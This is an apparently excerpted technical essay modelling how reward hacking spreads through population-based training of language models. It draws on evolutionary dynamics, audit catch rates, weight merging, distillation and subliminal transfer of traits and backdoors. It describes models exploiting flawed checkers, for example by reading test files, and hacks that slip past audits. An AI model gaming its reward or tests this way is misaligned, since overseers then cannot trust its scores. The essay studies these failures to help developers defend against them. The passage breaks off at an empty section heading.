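The replicator equation predicts that a variant with any payoff advantage will take over. In a population of 40 or eight networks, the variant may disappear first. The standard model of this is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (Keller and Uğurlu, 2024) describes it for a population of n individuals, i of them mutants. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces an individual chosen uniformly at random. Each mutant is r times as likely to be the parent as each non-mutant, so r = 1.1 means a 10% advantage. Without further mutation, the population eventually contains either only mutants, a state called fixation, or no mutants.

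The probability of fixation follows from a short argument. Let M be the current number of mutants. At every step, M is r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. The average value of r^(−M) therefore never changes, because the more likely rises and the less likely falls cancel out exactly. It starts at r^(−i). At the end it is r^(−n) if the mutants have taken over and 1 if they have died out. If ρ is the probability of fixation, then r^(−i) = ρ r^(−n) + (1 − ρ), which gives

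ρ = (1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−n)).

If the mutants have no advantage or disadvantage, ρ is simply i/n. For a variant that starts with one member, the formula gives:

| Payoff relative to the rest | Population of 8 | Population of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 8% | 0.2% |
| Equal | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% higher | 17% | 9% |
| 50% higher | 35% | 33% |

The hack in the coding example has a 50% advantage, so the replicator equation predicts that it will always take over the population. In the Moran process, however, a hack that starts in a single member dies out two times out of three. Chance matters so much in a population of eight that a variant with a 10% advantage is only about twice as likely to take over as one with a 10% disadvantage.

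A variant is much less likely to die out by chance once it has several members. Five hacking members out of 40 would take over the population 87% of the time with a 50% advantage, and 39% of the time with a 10% advantage. Larger populations also help, because the same share contains more members. A variant with a 10% advantage that starts with a tenth of the population takes over 32% of the time in a population of 40 and 98% of the time in a population of 400.

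The Moran process only approximates population-based training, because it removes individuals at random, including the best ones. Truncation selection removes only the lowest-ranked, so a hack that reliably ranks near the top is much less likely to die out than the table suggests. The result for equal payoffs still holds. If a rule treats all members alike and their scores have the same distribution, each of the n members is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population. So if solving and hacking earn the same and each starts with half the members, their ratio will drift until one of them has taken over, with an even chance for each, whereas the replicator equation predicts that the ratio will stay at one to one.

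Jaderberg and colleagues also found that with ten members or fewer, results on Atari games varied more from run to run and were sometimes worse, while 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains. Researchers still use small populations. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trained eight networks and had the worst fifth copy members of the best fifth. A fifth of eight is one or two networks, so all the copies in a round come from at most two networks.

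### Lucky evaluations

So far the hack's rank has reflected its true payoff, but a measured score also includes luck. If 40 members are equally good and their scores vary with normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the true level. With eight members, it will be about 1.4 standard deviations above.

In the coding example, the score of a solving member on ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The best of 40 such members therefore scores about 0.9 on average, the same as a hack with a true pass rate of 90%. Because that member's high score was due to luck, we should expect both it and its copies to score 0.6 next time. Copying it reduces the population's variety without improving its performance.

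The t-test rule makes fewer copies based on chance differences than truncation selection does. Among 40 equally good members, a test at the 5% level leads to about one copy per round, while truncation selection makes eight.

Luck during training can have a lasting effect on a member's weights. Jaderberg and colleagues counted it as a strength of their method that it quickly copies a member that gets lucky in its exploration, so the whole population benefits. The method also copies a member that happens to find a flaw in the checker.

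Developers could reduce the effect of lucky scores by re-evaluating donors before other members copy them. The 2017 algorithm re-evaluates a member after it has copied a donor, but it doesn't re-evaluate the donor first. The effect of a second evaluation depends on how much of the variance in scores is noise. If noise and real differences in ability contribute equally, a top member's lead will shrink by about half on average. Averaging four independent evaluations halves the standard deviation of the noise. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) point out in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* that averaging reduces noise but never removes it.

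However, a second evaluation with the same checker would help a hack spread. Members that solve the task and scored high by luck would fall back to 0.6, while members using the hack would score about 0.9 again and face less competition for the donor places. To catch the hack, the second evaluation would need a checker without the flaw that the hack exploits.

*The View from Nowhere* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own software, screened each new agent on ten tasks, tested the promising ones on 50 more, and picked the agent with the highest score on all 60. The researchers then evaluated that agent five more times on the same tasks. These repeated evaluations give a fairer estimate of how good the winner is, but they come too late to affect which agent wins. Because they use the same tasks, they also can't show whether the agent has learned to exploit those tasks.

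### Average payoffs and erratic payoffs

Noise can also change which variant selection favours in the long run. Goschin and colleagues proved this for infinitely large populations without mutation. Under proportional selection, where the chance of reproducing is proportional to the score, the variant with the highest average score takes over. Under a form of truncation in which only the top fraction θ reproduces and its offspring replace everyone, the variant with the highest score at that quantile takes over. If only the top 10% reproduces, for example, selection favours the variant with the highest value for the score it exceeds 10% of the time.

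They illustrated this with a dice game in which a player adds up rolls and can stop at any time, but loses everything on rolling a four. Each variant stopped at a target total of 10, 16 or 22. Proportional selection mostly favoured a target of 16. Truncation that kept the top half favoured the cautious target of 10, and truncation that kept the top tenth favoured the risky target of 22. Binary tournaments had no stable winner. The target of 16 usually beat 10, 10 usually beat 22, and 22 beat 16 just over half the time, so the variants' shares of the population cycled.

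Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, simulated a similar contest between two strategies with the same average payoff. One always earned 10, and the other earned 5 or 15 with equal probability. The erratic strategy won when less than half the population could reproduce, the steady one won when more than half could, and neither had an advantage at exactly half. But this pattern depended on the erratic strategy's payoffs being symmetric. When it earned 25 a tenth of the time and 8.33 otherwise, and the top 20% reproduced, the steady strategy won in nearly every run. The differences shrank when each individual's payoff was the sum of many draws, because the luck averaged out.

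These results do not transfer directly to population-based training, because truncation in the 2017 algorithm leaves the middle 60% of the population in place. A variant's spread therefore depends on how often it lands in the top fifth compared with the bottom fifth. An erratic variant with symmetric scores lands in both equally often, so it gains nothing on average from being erratic.

Asymmetric scores can reverse the outcome that the replicator equation predicts. Suppose honest members always score 0.6, while a rare hack scores 1.0 in 40% of evaluations and 0.5 in the rest. The hack averages 0.7, so it should spread under the replicator equation. Under truncation selection, however, 40% of its members rank at the top and 60% at the bottom, so it shrinks by about 20% per round. Conversely, a hack with a lower average than honest work can spread if it usually scores slightly higher and occasionally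 fails badly.

### Which predictions survive

Some of the replicator equation's predictions don't depend on the exact copying rule. A variant that always earns more than every other will tend to spread under all of these rules, although in a small population chance can eliminate it if it doesn't reliably rank near the top. Nachbar, in *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games*, proved more generally that a class of selection dynamics that includes the replicator equation converges in dominance-solvable games, where repeatedly discarding strategies that always do worse than some alternative leaves only one. None of the copying rules uses true return either, so the average score can still rise while true return falls.

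Truncation selection also preserves the invasion barrier if scores are exact. In the earlier example where audits work best while hacking is rare, the hack earns less than honest work when its share of the population is below one third, and more when its share is higher. Under truncation selection, a hack that starts at 5% ranks last and disappears in one round, while one that starts at 40% ranks first and takes over in three rounds.

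The equation's predictions about speed fail, and so do some of its predictions about audits. If a member's score is its average over many tasks, the threshold catch rate in the coding example is still one third, but a catch rate below that no longer slows the hack down. At a catch rate of 20%, the hack still ranks first and takes over in seven rounds.

If a member caught even once loses its whole score for that round, the threshold itself changes. A rare hack then ranks at the top when audits miss it and at the bottom when they catch it, so it spreads unless they catch it at least half the time. Harsher penalties make no difference, because a member in last place can't fall lower. At a catch rate of 40%, the replicator equation predicts that the hack will die out, but under truncation it grows to half the population and then, on average, stops. At that point the caught hacks fill the bottom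 fifth and some of the uncaught ones fill the top fifth, so honest members are neither copied nor replaced.

Truncation selection can also prevent stable coexistence. In another earlier example, where the catch rate equals the hack's share, the hack settles at one third of the population under the replicator equation. Under truncation selection in a population of 40, a hack with eight members (20%) ranks first and grows to 16 (40%). Audits then catch it so often that it ranks last, the next round cuts it back to eight, and the cycle repeats.

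*A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* (Ficici, Melnik and Pollack, 2005) found such failures to be common. It studied simple games in which proportional selection leads to a stable mixture of strategies that is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Truncation, ranking and tournament selection never reached the mixture, and produced cycles, chaos or rest points with no justification in game theory. Boltzmann selection was the only alternative that reached it, and only when selection was weak enough. This method chooses parents in proportion to an exponential of their score, as in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*.

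The effect of truncation selection can also depend on where the cut-off lies. *Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation* (Bauch and Morsky, 2016) studies a version in which everyone above a fixed score survives and reproduces equally. This version gives the replicator equation again if payoffs are equally variable for every pairing of strategies. If they aren't, the choice of cut-off can make any rest point at which some strategy is absent either stable or unstable. A population of only hackers could then resist invasion by honest members at one cut-off but not at another, even with the same average payoffs.

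Zhang and Morsky (2025), in *Worst-case control via linear programming*, examined the same rule when payoffs have almost no noise. Individuals then gain nothing from exceeding the cut-off by a wider margin, so any mixture in which everyone exceeds it stays unchanged. One of their examples is the hawk–dove game, a model of animal conflict in which aggressive hawks do well against doves but badly against each other. With their payoffs, the replicator equation has one stable mixture, which is half hawks and half doves. With a cut-off of zero, any share of hawks up to 64% stays unchanged, so the outcome depends on the starting share.

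## Continued training as mutation

In the replicator equation, only copying changes a variant's share. Members of a training population also change through their own training. Jaderberg and colleagues left enough time between copying rounds for significant gradient-based learning, which can turn a member from one variant into another. A member that solves its coding tasks may read the test file, earn full reward, and do so more often after the next update. By the next copying round, it has become a hacking member without copying another member. A hacking member can also lose the hack, for instance if its training reward includes penalties from audits.

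Biologists face the same problem when offspring differ from their parents. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that a replicator–mutator equation must then replace the replicator equation.

### The replicator–mutator equation

*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) gives a general form:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ f̄,

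where qⱼᵢ is the probability that type j mutates to type i. If no type ever mutates, this is the replicator equation again. Mutation in this form accompanies reproduction, which suits genes. Networks change during training whether or not anyone copies them, so a separate mutation term fits them better. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, add a term M(cᵢ − xᵢ) to the replicator equation, where M is the strength of mutation and the cᵢ are the shares that mutation alone would produce.

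For a hacking variant with share x and a solving variant with share 1 − x, this becomes

dx/dt = s x(1 − x) + u(1 − x) − v x.

Here s is the hack's advantage in copying, the payoff difference f_H − f_S in the replicator equation. Solving members learn the hack at rate u, and hacking members lose it at rate v. (In Bauer and colleagues' notation, M = u + v and c = u/(u + v).) The rates s, u and v need the same unit of time, which from here on is one copying round.

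Suppose hacking and solving receive the same selection score and no member loses the hack, so s = v = 0. The equation reduces to dx/dt = u(1 − x), and the hack still takes over. If u = 0.02, about 2% of solving members learn the hack each round. In a population that starts with no hacks, half the members hack after 35 rounds and 99% after 230. If hacking members also lose the hack at a rate of v = 0.01, the hacking share settles at u/(u + v), or two thirds.

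Copying speeds this up considerably. With s = 0.3, as in the coding example, and u = 0.02, the hack goes from zero to half the population in about 9 rounds.

Mutation also spoils the straight line that the log-odds followed earlier. Dividing the equation by x(1 − x) shows that the log-odds now rise at a rate of

s + u/x − v/(1 − x).

When 1% of members hack and u = 0.02, the middle term is 2, nearly seven times the copying advantage of 0.3. A researcher who fitted a line to the early data would badly overestimate how much the selection score favours the hack. Training adds more hackers than copying does until the hack's share reaches u/s, about 7% in this example.

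Even slow mutation can undo the protection that audits provide. In the earlier example where audits work best while hacking is rare, a hack that started below one third of the population died out. If training also converts solving members to hacking at a rate of u = 0.01, hacking rises from zero to 9% of the population and stays there, and the invasion barrier drops from 33% to 24%. If u is above 0.0125, the barrier disappears and the hack takes over even when no members have it at the start.

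The other audit example, where the catch rate equals the hack's share, still has a stable mixture, but setting u = 0.02 raises the share of hackers in it from 33% to 39%. The hack then earns 0.55 and the solving variant 0.60. Hackers persist despite earning less because training keeps producing more of them. Bauer and colleagues point out that, in general, rest points with mutation are usually only approximate Nash equilibria, with an error that depends on the strength of mutation.

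### Many founders instead of one

In an honest population of 40 with u = 0.02, training produces an average of 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 new hacking members per round. The chance of at least one new hacking member is 55% in one round and 98% over five.

In the Moran process, a hack with a 50% advantage that starts in a single member dies out two times out of three. If ten members find it separately and their lineages survive or die out independently, all ten lineages die out less than 2% of the time. At 0.8 discoveries per round, it takes about 13 rounds for ten members to find the hack. When members keep finding the hack, chance can therefore delay its spread but is unlikely to prevent it.

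Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain that a finite population behaves much like an infinite one when the product of population size and mutation rate is well above one. When the product is well below one, the population usually fixes or loses each mutation before the next arises. At u = 0.02, a population of 40 falls between these cases, with a product of 0.8. With eight members the product is 0.16, so a new hack appears about every six rounds and the fate of each founder matters much more.

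A hack is also harder to remove when several members learn it independently. If a developer restored the first hacking member and all its descendants from older weights, the hack would remain in the other members that had learned it. Their exploits may also differ, and exploits with different payoffs count as separate variants.

A constant u is a simplification, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model has tried. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hacking set in after a particular training step in some settings and never appeared in others, possibly because the behaviour was too rare to discover in time. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a hack can become reliable once discovered. So u probably stays near zero for a while and then jumps. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also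 found that the tendency to hack varied substantially between model families. Copies of one donor start from identical weights, so if the donor was close to discovering the hack, u rises for all of them together and the founders are not fully independent.

Developers can lower the mutation rate u without changing the selection score. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) delayed reward hacking by confining gradient updates to directions taken from clean training (*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

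The interval between copying rounds also affects u. If 0.2% of solving members learn the hack per million actions, u is 0.002 with rounds a million actions apart and about 0.02 with rounds ten million apart. Both intervals fall within the range that Jaderberg and colleagues used.

### Random and directed change

In biology, mutation is random in the sense that a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely to occur. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) notes that models typically represent mutation as diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through still water. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) analyses how diffusion affects a population whose traits follow a bell curve, with payoffs that are quadratic in those traits. The strength of mutation appears in the equation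 for the spread of the traits but not in the equation for their average. Mutation supplies variety, and selection acts on that variety to move the average. Without mutation, the spread shrinks towards zero when selection favours a single best value.

A gradient update moves the average directly. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one step of any learning process as

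Δθ = M f + b + ξ.

θ stands for the parameters, which in a neural network are its weights. The force f is typically the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and M (unrelated to Bauer and colleagues' M) rescales it. The bias b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. Random mutation belongs in ξ. A gradient update is mostly M f, with some noise because each update uses only a sample of the training data. Since the performance in question is the training reward, the force points towards the hack whenever hacking a little more would raise that reward.

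In the two-variant equation, gradient training makes u and v depend on the training reward, whereas random mutation would leave them unrelated to payoff. u tends to be large and v small if the reward favours the hack, and the reverse if the reward penalises it.

Population-based training also makes random changes, but the *explore* step applies them to the hyperparameters, not the weights. Xu and colleagues multiply or divide a setting by a random factor, with equal probability, and they also perturb the hyperparameters of some weak members that have not copied anyone. These changes affect the hack's share only later, through u and v. A higher learning rate, for example, may let one successful exploit shift the policy further. Members can copy a donor's hyperparameters along with its weights, so copying can also spread settings under which members learn the hack quickly, and selection may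 therefore raise u itself.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how much random changes to hyperparameters contribute to ordinary performance. On the puzzle benchmark Enigmata, they compared eight independent learners, a population that copied without perturbing hyperparameters, and a population that did both. Starting from well-tuned settings, average test accuracy was 75.4% for the independent learners, 77.7% with copying alone, and 77.6% with both. Starting from poor settings, the figures were 40.9%, 70.1% and 76.4%. Gradient training with copying matched the full method in the first case and produced most of the gain in the second. The experiment measured accuracy, not hacking, but a hack that raises the score would benefit from the same combination.

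Copying must also preserve what a member learns. Population-based training does this by giving the copy the trained weights. Jaderberg and colleagues compare their method to Lamarckian algorithms, named after the biologist who held that animals pass on traits acquired during life. Frank calls this heritable learning and contrasts it with a system by Fernando and colleagues. Networks in that system trained by gradient descent, and their final performance determined how many offspring they had, but the offspring inherited only the initial weights. A learned hack would therefore be lost when the network that learned it was gone. Selection could still favour initial weights that make the hack easy to learn, so each generation might rediscover it faster than the last.

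### When training rewards the hack and selection penalises it

Suppose the hack can fool the training checker, but the selection score comes from hidden tests that catch it. Training now produces members that hack, and copying removes them. Let the solving variant's payoff be 1 and the hack's be 1 − s, so s is now the hack's disadvantage. Assume also that no member loses the hack through training.

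The average payoff is 1 − sx. A solving member exceeds it by sx, so copying makes the solving variant grow at a rate of sx per head, while training removes solving members at a rate of u. The solving variant's share, y = 1 − x, therefore changes at

dy/dt = y(sx − u).

It stops changing when sx = u, which gives a hacking share of

x = u/s.

If s = 0.2 and u = 0.05, the hack settles at 25% of the population. Training creates hackers faster than copying removes them below that share, and more slowly above it. Biologists call this a mutation–selection balance. The formula works only if u is smaller than s. A solving member's advantage over the average is at most s, a limit it approaches when almost every other member hacks. If u exceeds s, training turns solving members into hackers faster than copying can replace them, and the solving variant disappears despite its higher selection score.

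The average selection score is a poor measure of how many members are hacking. At the balance it equals 1 − s(u/s) = 1 − u, whatever the penalty s. With u = 0.05, a penalty of 0.2 leaves 25% of members hacking and a penalty of 0.5 leaves 10%, but the average score is 0.95 in both cases.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found this kind of loss in 1971 while studying how long genomes evolve when copying makes frequent errors. At high error rates the fittest sequence becomes rare within a cloud of its own mutants, which Eigen and Peter Schuster later called a quasispecies. Above a critical rate, the error threshold, selection can't maintain the fittest sequence at all. Bull and colleagues reproduce the result with just two genotypes. They multiply each genotype's fitness by the fraction of its offspring that are free of mutations and call the product its replacement rate. The fitter genotype survives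 only if its replacement rate is higher. For payoffs of 1 and 1 − s, and no mutation away from the hack, this requires

1 × (1 − u) > 1 − s,

or u < s, the same condition as before. The hack plays the part of the inferior mutant. One difference is that mutations in Eigen's model are copying errors, while here the training reward drives them.

Bull and colleagues stress that the fitter type declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, although the word "threshold" suggests a sudden collapse. With s = 0.2, the hack's share is 50% at u = 0.10, 75% at u = 0.15 and 95% at u = 0.19. Hackers can therefore make up most of the population even when the mutation rate is below the threshold at which the solving variant is lost.

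Adding members to the population would not help much. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that the threshold occurs even in an infinite population and depends only weakly on population size. The threshold also depends on which mutations are possible and how much they reduce fitness, so the formula u = s is specific to this two-variant case.

Copying more often would help preserve the solving variant, because it leaves less time for mutation between rounds. If members train five times as long between rounds and the penalty per round stays at 0.2, u rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. This is above the threshold, so the population loses the solving variant even though the training reward and selection score are unchanged.

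Truncation selection is much more effective against the hack if scores are exact. In a population of 40 with u = 0.05, the two members that learn the hack in a typical round rank last, and both copy honest donors at the next comparison. The hack's share therefore alternates between zero and about 5% instead of settling at 25%. The threshold also changes, so that training eliminates honest members only if it converts more than half of them to the hack per round, no matter how small the penalty is. This is because each honest member is a donor when they are rare and gains one copy per round on average, which doubles their number.

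The rule that Xu and colleagues used for language models replaces members less readily. They worried that noisy evaluations and frequent replacement would reduce the population's diversity, so a member in the bottom quarter copies a donor only if it trails the best comparable member by more than a set margin. If the hack lowers a member's selection score by less than that margin and members are otherwise equal, copying never removes it. In that case s is effectively zero, and training spreads the hack through the whole population despite the lower score.

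Training sometimes reverses a hack, and this removes the sharp threshold. Bull and colleagues show that with any mutation back to the fitter type, that type never disappears completely. If s = 0.2 and u = 0.25, the solving variant is lost when the rate of reverse mutation, v, is 0, but keeps a share of 12% when v = 0.01. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) adds that in the standard models with fixed payoffs, if mutation can lead from every type to every other, the population approaches the same stable mixture from any starting shares. In a population of eight, 12% is about one network, so chance will often remove the solving variant until training produces it again.

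Error thresholds can also favour an honest policy that is slightly worse at the task. For example, if one honest policy scores 1.0 but turns into the hack at a rate of 0.15, and another scores 0.9 but turns into it at a rate of 0.02, their replacement rates are 0.85 and 0.88. The second therefore displaces the first despite its lower score. Bull and colleagues call this "survival of the flattest", because the winner sits on a broad plateau in the fitness landscape, where mutations do little harm, while the loser sits on a narrow peak.

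The selection score can also reward the hack while the training reward penalises it. If the hack's copying advantage is s and training removes the hack at rate v, its share settles at 1 − v/s, provided v is smaller than s. With s = 0.2 and v = 0.05, that share is 75%. If v is larger than s, the hack dies out.

### Separating copying from learning

The two-variant equation treats hacking as all or nothing, but a real member may hack on 10% of its tasks. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, handles such gradual differences. Let zᵢ be the fraction of tasks on which member i hacks. Let wᵢ be the number of members descended from it after a copying round, counting itself if it survives. In a population of fixed size, w averages one. The change in the average hacking rate is then

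Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance is the part of the change due to copying, and it measures whether members that hack more also leave more descendants. The second term is the average change within each lineage, weighted by the number of descendants. It covers everything that members learn or forget through training.

For example, a population of ten might have two members that hack on 80% of tasks and eight that hack on 10%, for an average hacking rate of 24%. One of the eight then copies one of the two. The donor has w = 2, the overwritten member has w = 0 and the others have w = 1. Three members now hack on 80% of tasks and seven on 10%, so the average is 31%. Training then adds 5 percentage points to each of the seven and leaves the other three unchanged, which raises the average to 34.5%.

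| Step | Average hacking rate | Change | Term in the Price equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24% | | |
| One member copies a hacking donor | 31% | +7 points | Cov(w, z) |
| Training changes seven members | 34.5% | +3.5 points | E(w Δz) |

Copying accounts for two thirds of the increase. A developer who wanted to stop the increase would have to correct both the selection score and the training reward, because members would still learn the hack on their own if only the selection score were corrected. Without copying, members that gained 5 percentage points per round would go from 10% to 80% in 14 rounds.

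The replicator–mutator equation is a special case of this accounting. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) shows how to recover replicator dynamics by setting z to 1 for members of a variant and 0 for all others, so that the average of z is the variant's share, x. Over a short interval, the covariance then corresponds to s x(1 − x), and the second term to u(1 − x) − v x.

However, the Price equation can't predict the next round. It holds for any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that predictions require further assumptions about replication, inheritance and variation, such as those in the replicator–mutator equation. A positive covariance also doesn't prove that hacking caused the copying. The donor in the example might have scored well because it was better at mathematics, or because it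 was lucky, and the 7 points would be the same. To find the cause, a developer could score the donor again with the exploit blocked.

The split is still useful when the hacking rate appears stable. In the balance with s = 0.2 and u = 0.05, a quarter of the members hack in every round because the covariance term of −3.75 percentage points per round cancels the training term of +3.75. If the developer took the constant rate as a sign that training had stopped producing hacks and turned copying off, half the population would be hacking about eight rounds later.

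## Inheritance that is not cloning

When one member of a population copies another, it inherits the donor's entire network, along with its hyperparameters and, in some versions, its optimiser state. It therefore inherits all of the donor's behaviour, not just the behaviour that earned the high score. If a donor that hacks its reward is also rude to users, every copy is rude to them too.

### Traits that travel with a hack

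A trait can spread because it is copied along with a hack that raises the score, which biologists call hitchhiking. In the population of 40 where a top-ranked hack takes over in seven rounds, a habit that only the first hacking member has would also go from 2.5% of the population to 100% in that time, even if it adds nothing to the score. A harmful trait can hitchhike too if it lowers the score by less than the hack raises it. Under the replicator equation, a hack that adds 0.3 to the score and a defect that subtracts 0.1 spread together as one variant with an advantage of 0.2. If the selection score doesn't measure a harmful trait at all, the trait doesn't reduce the hack's advantage.

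Hitchhiking is weaker when several members find the hack independently. If ten members find it and only one of them is rude, about a tenth of the final population will be rude on average.

Some traits may accompany a hack because learning the hack produces them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned low-stakes hacks from demonstrations, then hacked in new environments and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic researchers found strong and consistent misalignment in models that had learned to hack. But when Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reliably reproduced the hacking with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. If three in ten hacking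 members become misaligned, and one hacking member chosen at random founds the whole population, there is a 30% chance that every member ends up misaligned. With many founders, the population would more likely be a mixture.

Because this inheritance is Lamarckian, the recipient gets the whole of any hack the donor acquired just before a copying round. The optimiser state matters much less than the weights, because new gradients soon replace the old ones in its running averages. With common settings, the donor's contribution to the average gradient halves within seven updates, and its contribution to the average squared gradient halves in about 700.

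### Two parents

In sexual species, offspring mix the genes of two parents, which over generations separates a useful gene from the traits inherited with it. Networks can also have two parents. Xu and colleagues take each hyperparameter at random from either the donor or the recipient, but they copy all the weights from the donor, so a hack survives intact.

Mixing weights is harder. The simplest method averages each weight in one network with the weight in the same position in the other. This usually fails if the networks started from different random weights, because weights in the same position may have different functions in the two networks.

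A network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons shows the problem. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are also 1 and −1, the network returns x. Swapping the neurons gives a second network, with input weights of −1 and 1 and output weights of −1 and 1, that also returns x. But averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the resulting network returns zero for every input.

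Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier. For two networks θₐ and θ_b with loss L, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) defines it as the largest value, for any λ between 0 and 1, of

L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θₐ) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)].

The first term is the loss of the mixed network, and the bracket is the parents' losses mixed in the same proportions. If the barrier is close to zero, averaging works. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's can reduce the barrier to about zero in wide networks. According to the paper, enough extra width could make merging work even without reordering.

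Reordering doesn't solve every case, though. Multiplying a neuron's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's answers unchanged. If both weights start at 1, averaging the original and rescaled networks gives an input weight of 5.5 and an output weight of 0.55, so the averaged network returns about three times the right answer. With a factor of 100, it returns about 25 times the right answer. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily large.

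Networks with a shared history are easier to merge. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) notes that averaging can combine networks from the same training trajectory when there is no barrier between them. *Darwin Family* (2026) adds that simple averaging works well when the parents are close in function and training history, but can degrade performance when they have specialised differently. Populations of language models have the advantage of shared history because their members usually start from one pretrained model, and each copying step gives two members a recent common ancestor.

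*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) uses two-parent inheritance in population-based training. The population's members are adapters, small sets of weights added to a single frozen language model. Four adapters write programming problems and four try to solve them. Every ten training steps, children of the highest-ranked adapters replace the lowest-ranked quarter of each group. Some children inherit one parent's weights with random changes, which the 2017 algorithm never makes. Others have two parents, and one method flips a coin for each block of weights to decide which parent supplies it. In tests with parents trained on different kinds of task, the children recovered to nearly their parents' reward within about 20 steps and performed well on both kinds.

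Creus Castanyer and colleagues didn't test reward hacks. If hacks combine as skills do, a child could inherit one exploit from each parent. But if a hack needs five particular blocks from the hacking parent, the coin-flip method passes on all five only one time in 32. Averaging may weaken a hack instead of removing it. If one parent hacks on 98% of tasks and the other on 2%, and the log-odds of hacking average as the weights do, the child hacks on half of its tasks. If the training reward favours the hack, further training will strengthen it again.

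Evidence on how merging affects other unwanted behaviour is mixed. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which averaging removed backdoors (planted behaviours set off by a particular trigger), but it also warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that neither parent did. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026), which merged models of different sizes, warns that the merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour from its sources.

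How fast a rare hack spreads depends on h, the chance that a child of one hacking and one honest parent will hack. In the population of 40, eight donors produce eight children per round. Each child has two parents, so each donor has two children on average, and a rare hacking donor's partner is nearly always honest. The hack therefore gains about 2h members per hacking donor each round. At h = 0.5 it spreads as fast as it does under cloning, while at h = 0.1 a single hacking donor adds about one member every five rounds.

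### Learning from another network's output

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Training gradually changes the student's own weights, so the two networks can have different architectures. If the teacher's programs exploit the checker, the student learns the exploit along with everything else.

Deleting the exploits from the teacher's outputs may not stop the student from learning to hack. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers generated answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every answer that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model hacked more afterwards, and the reasoning that accompanied the remaining answers focused on hacking more than usual. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* found that changing the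 prompt between generation and training reduces such behaviour if the generation prompt encourages it less than the training prompt does.

Traits can also pass between models through text that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to owls, then train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. Subliminal learning has occurred if the student now favours owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this mainly to the student learning a direction in its internal activity that is close to the one producing the teacher's bias.

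The effect at first seemed to require a teacher and student that started from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that it doesn't, although relatedness makes a large difference. For a family of small language models called Pythia, they counted how often a student favoured the teacher's chosen animal more than every control student did. The last column covers only the students that did so:

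| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

After several rounds of copying, members of a population are closely related, so subliminal learning between them should be relatively strong. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, which are much simpler than an exploit. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that capabilities and backdoors can pass to a student in the same way. One of its experiments removed task-related tokens from the teacher's predicted probabilities as well as from the text.

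Distillation can also create a hack. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, which gives the student a new score to exploit. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) traced a collapse in training to a teacher that gave high scores to rare, defective answers, which the student then produced increasingly often. In the replicator–mutator equation, this would count as mutation because the student can acquire the hack without any other member having it.

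Networks may also share training data without one teaching the other. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and tested on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. If members of a population trained on a common pool of attempts, one member's hack could therefore reach all the others, though its effects would depend on the model.

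### Adding contact to the equation

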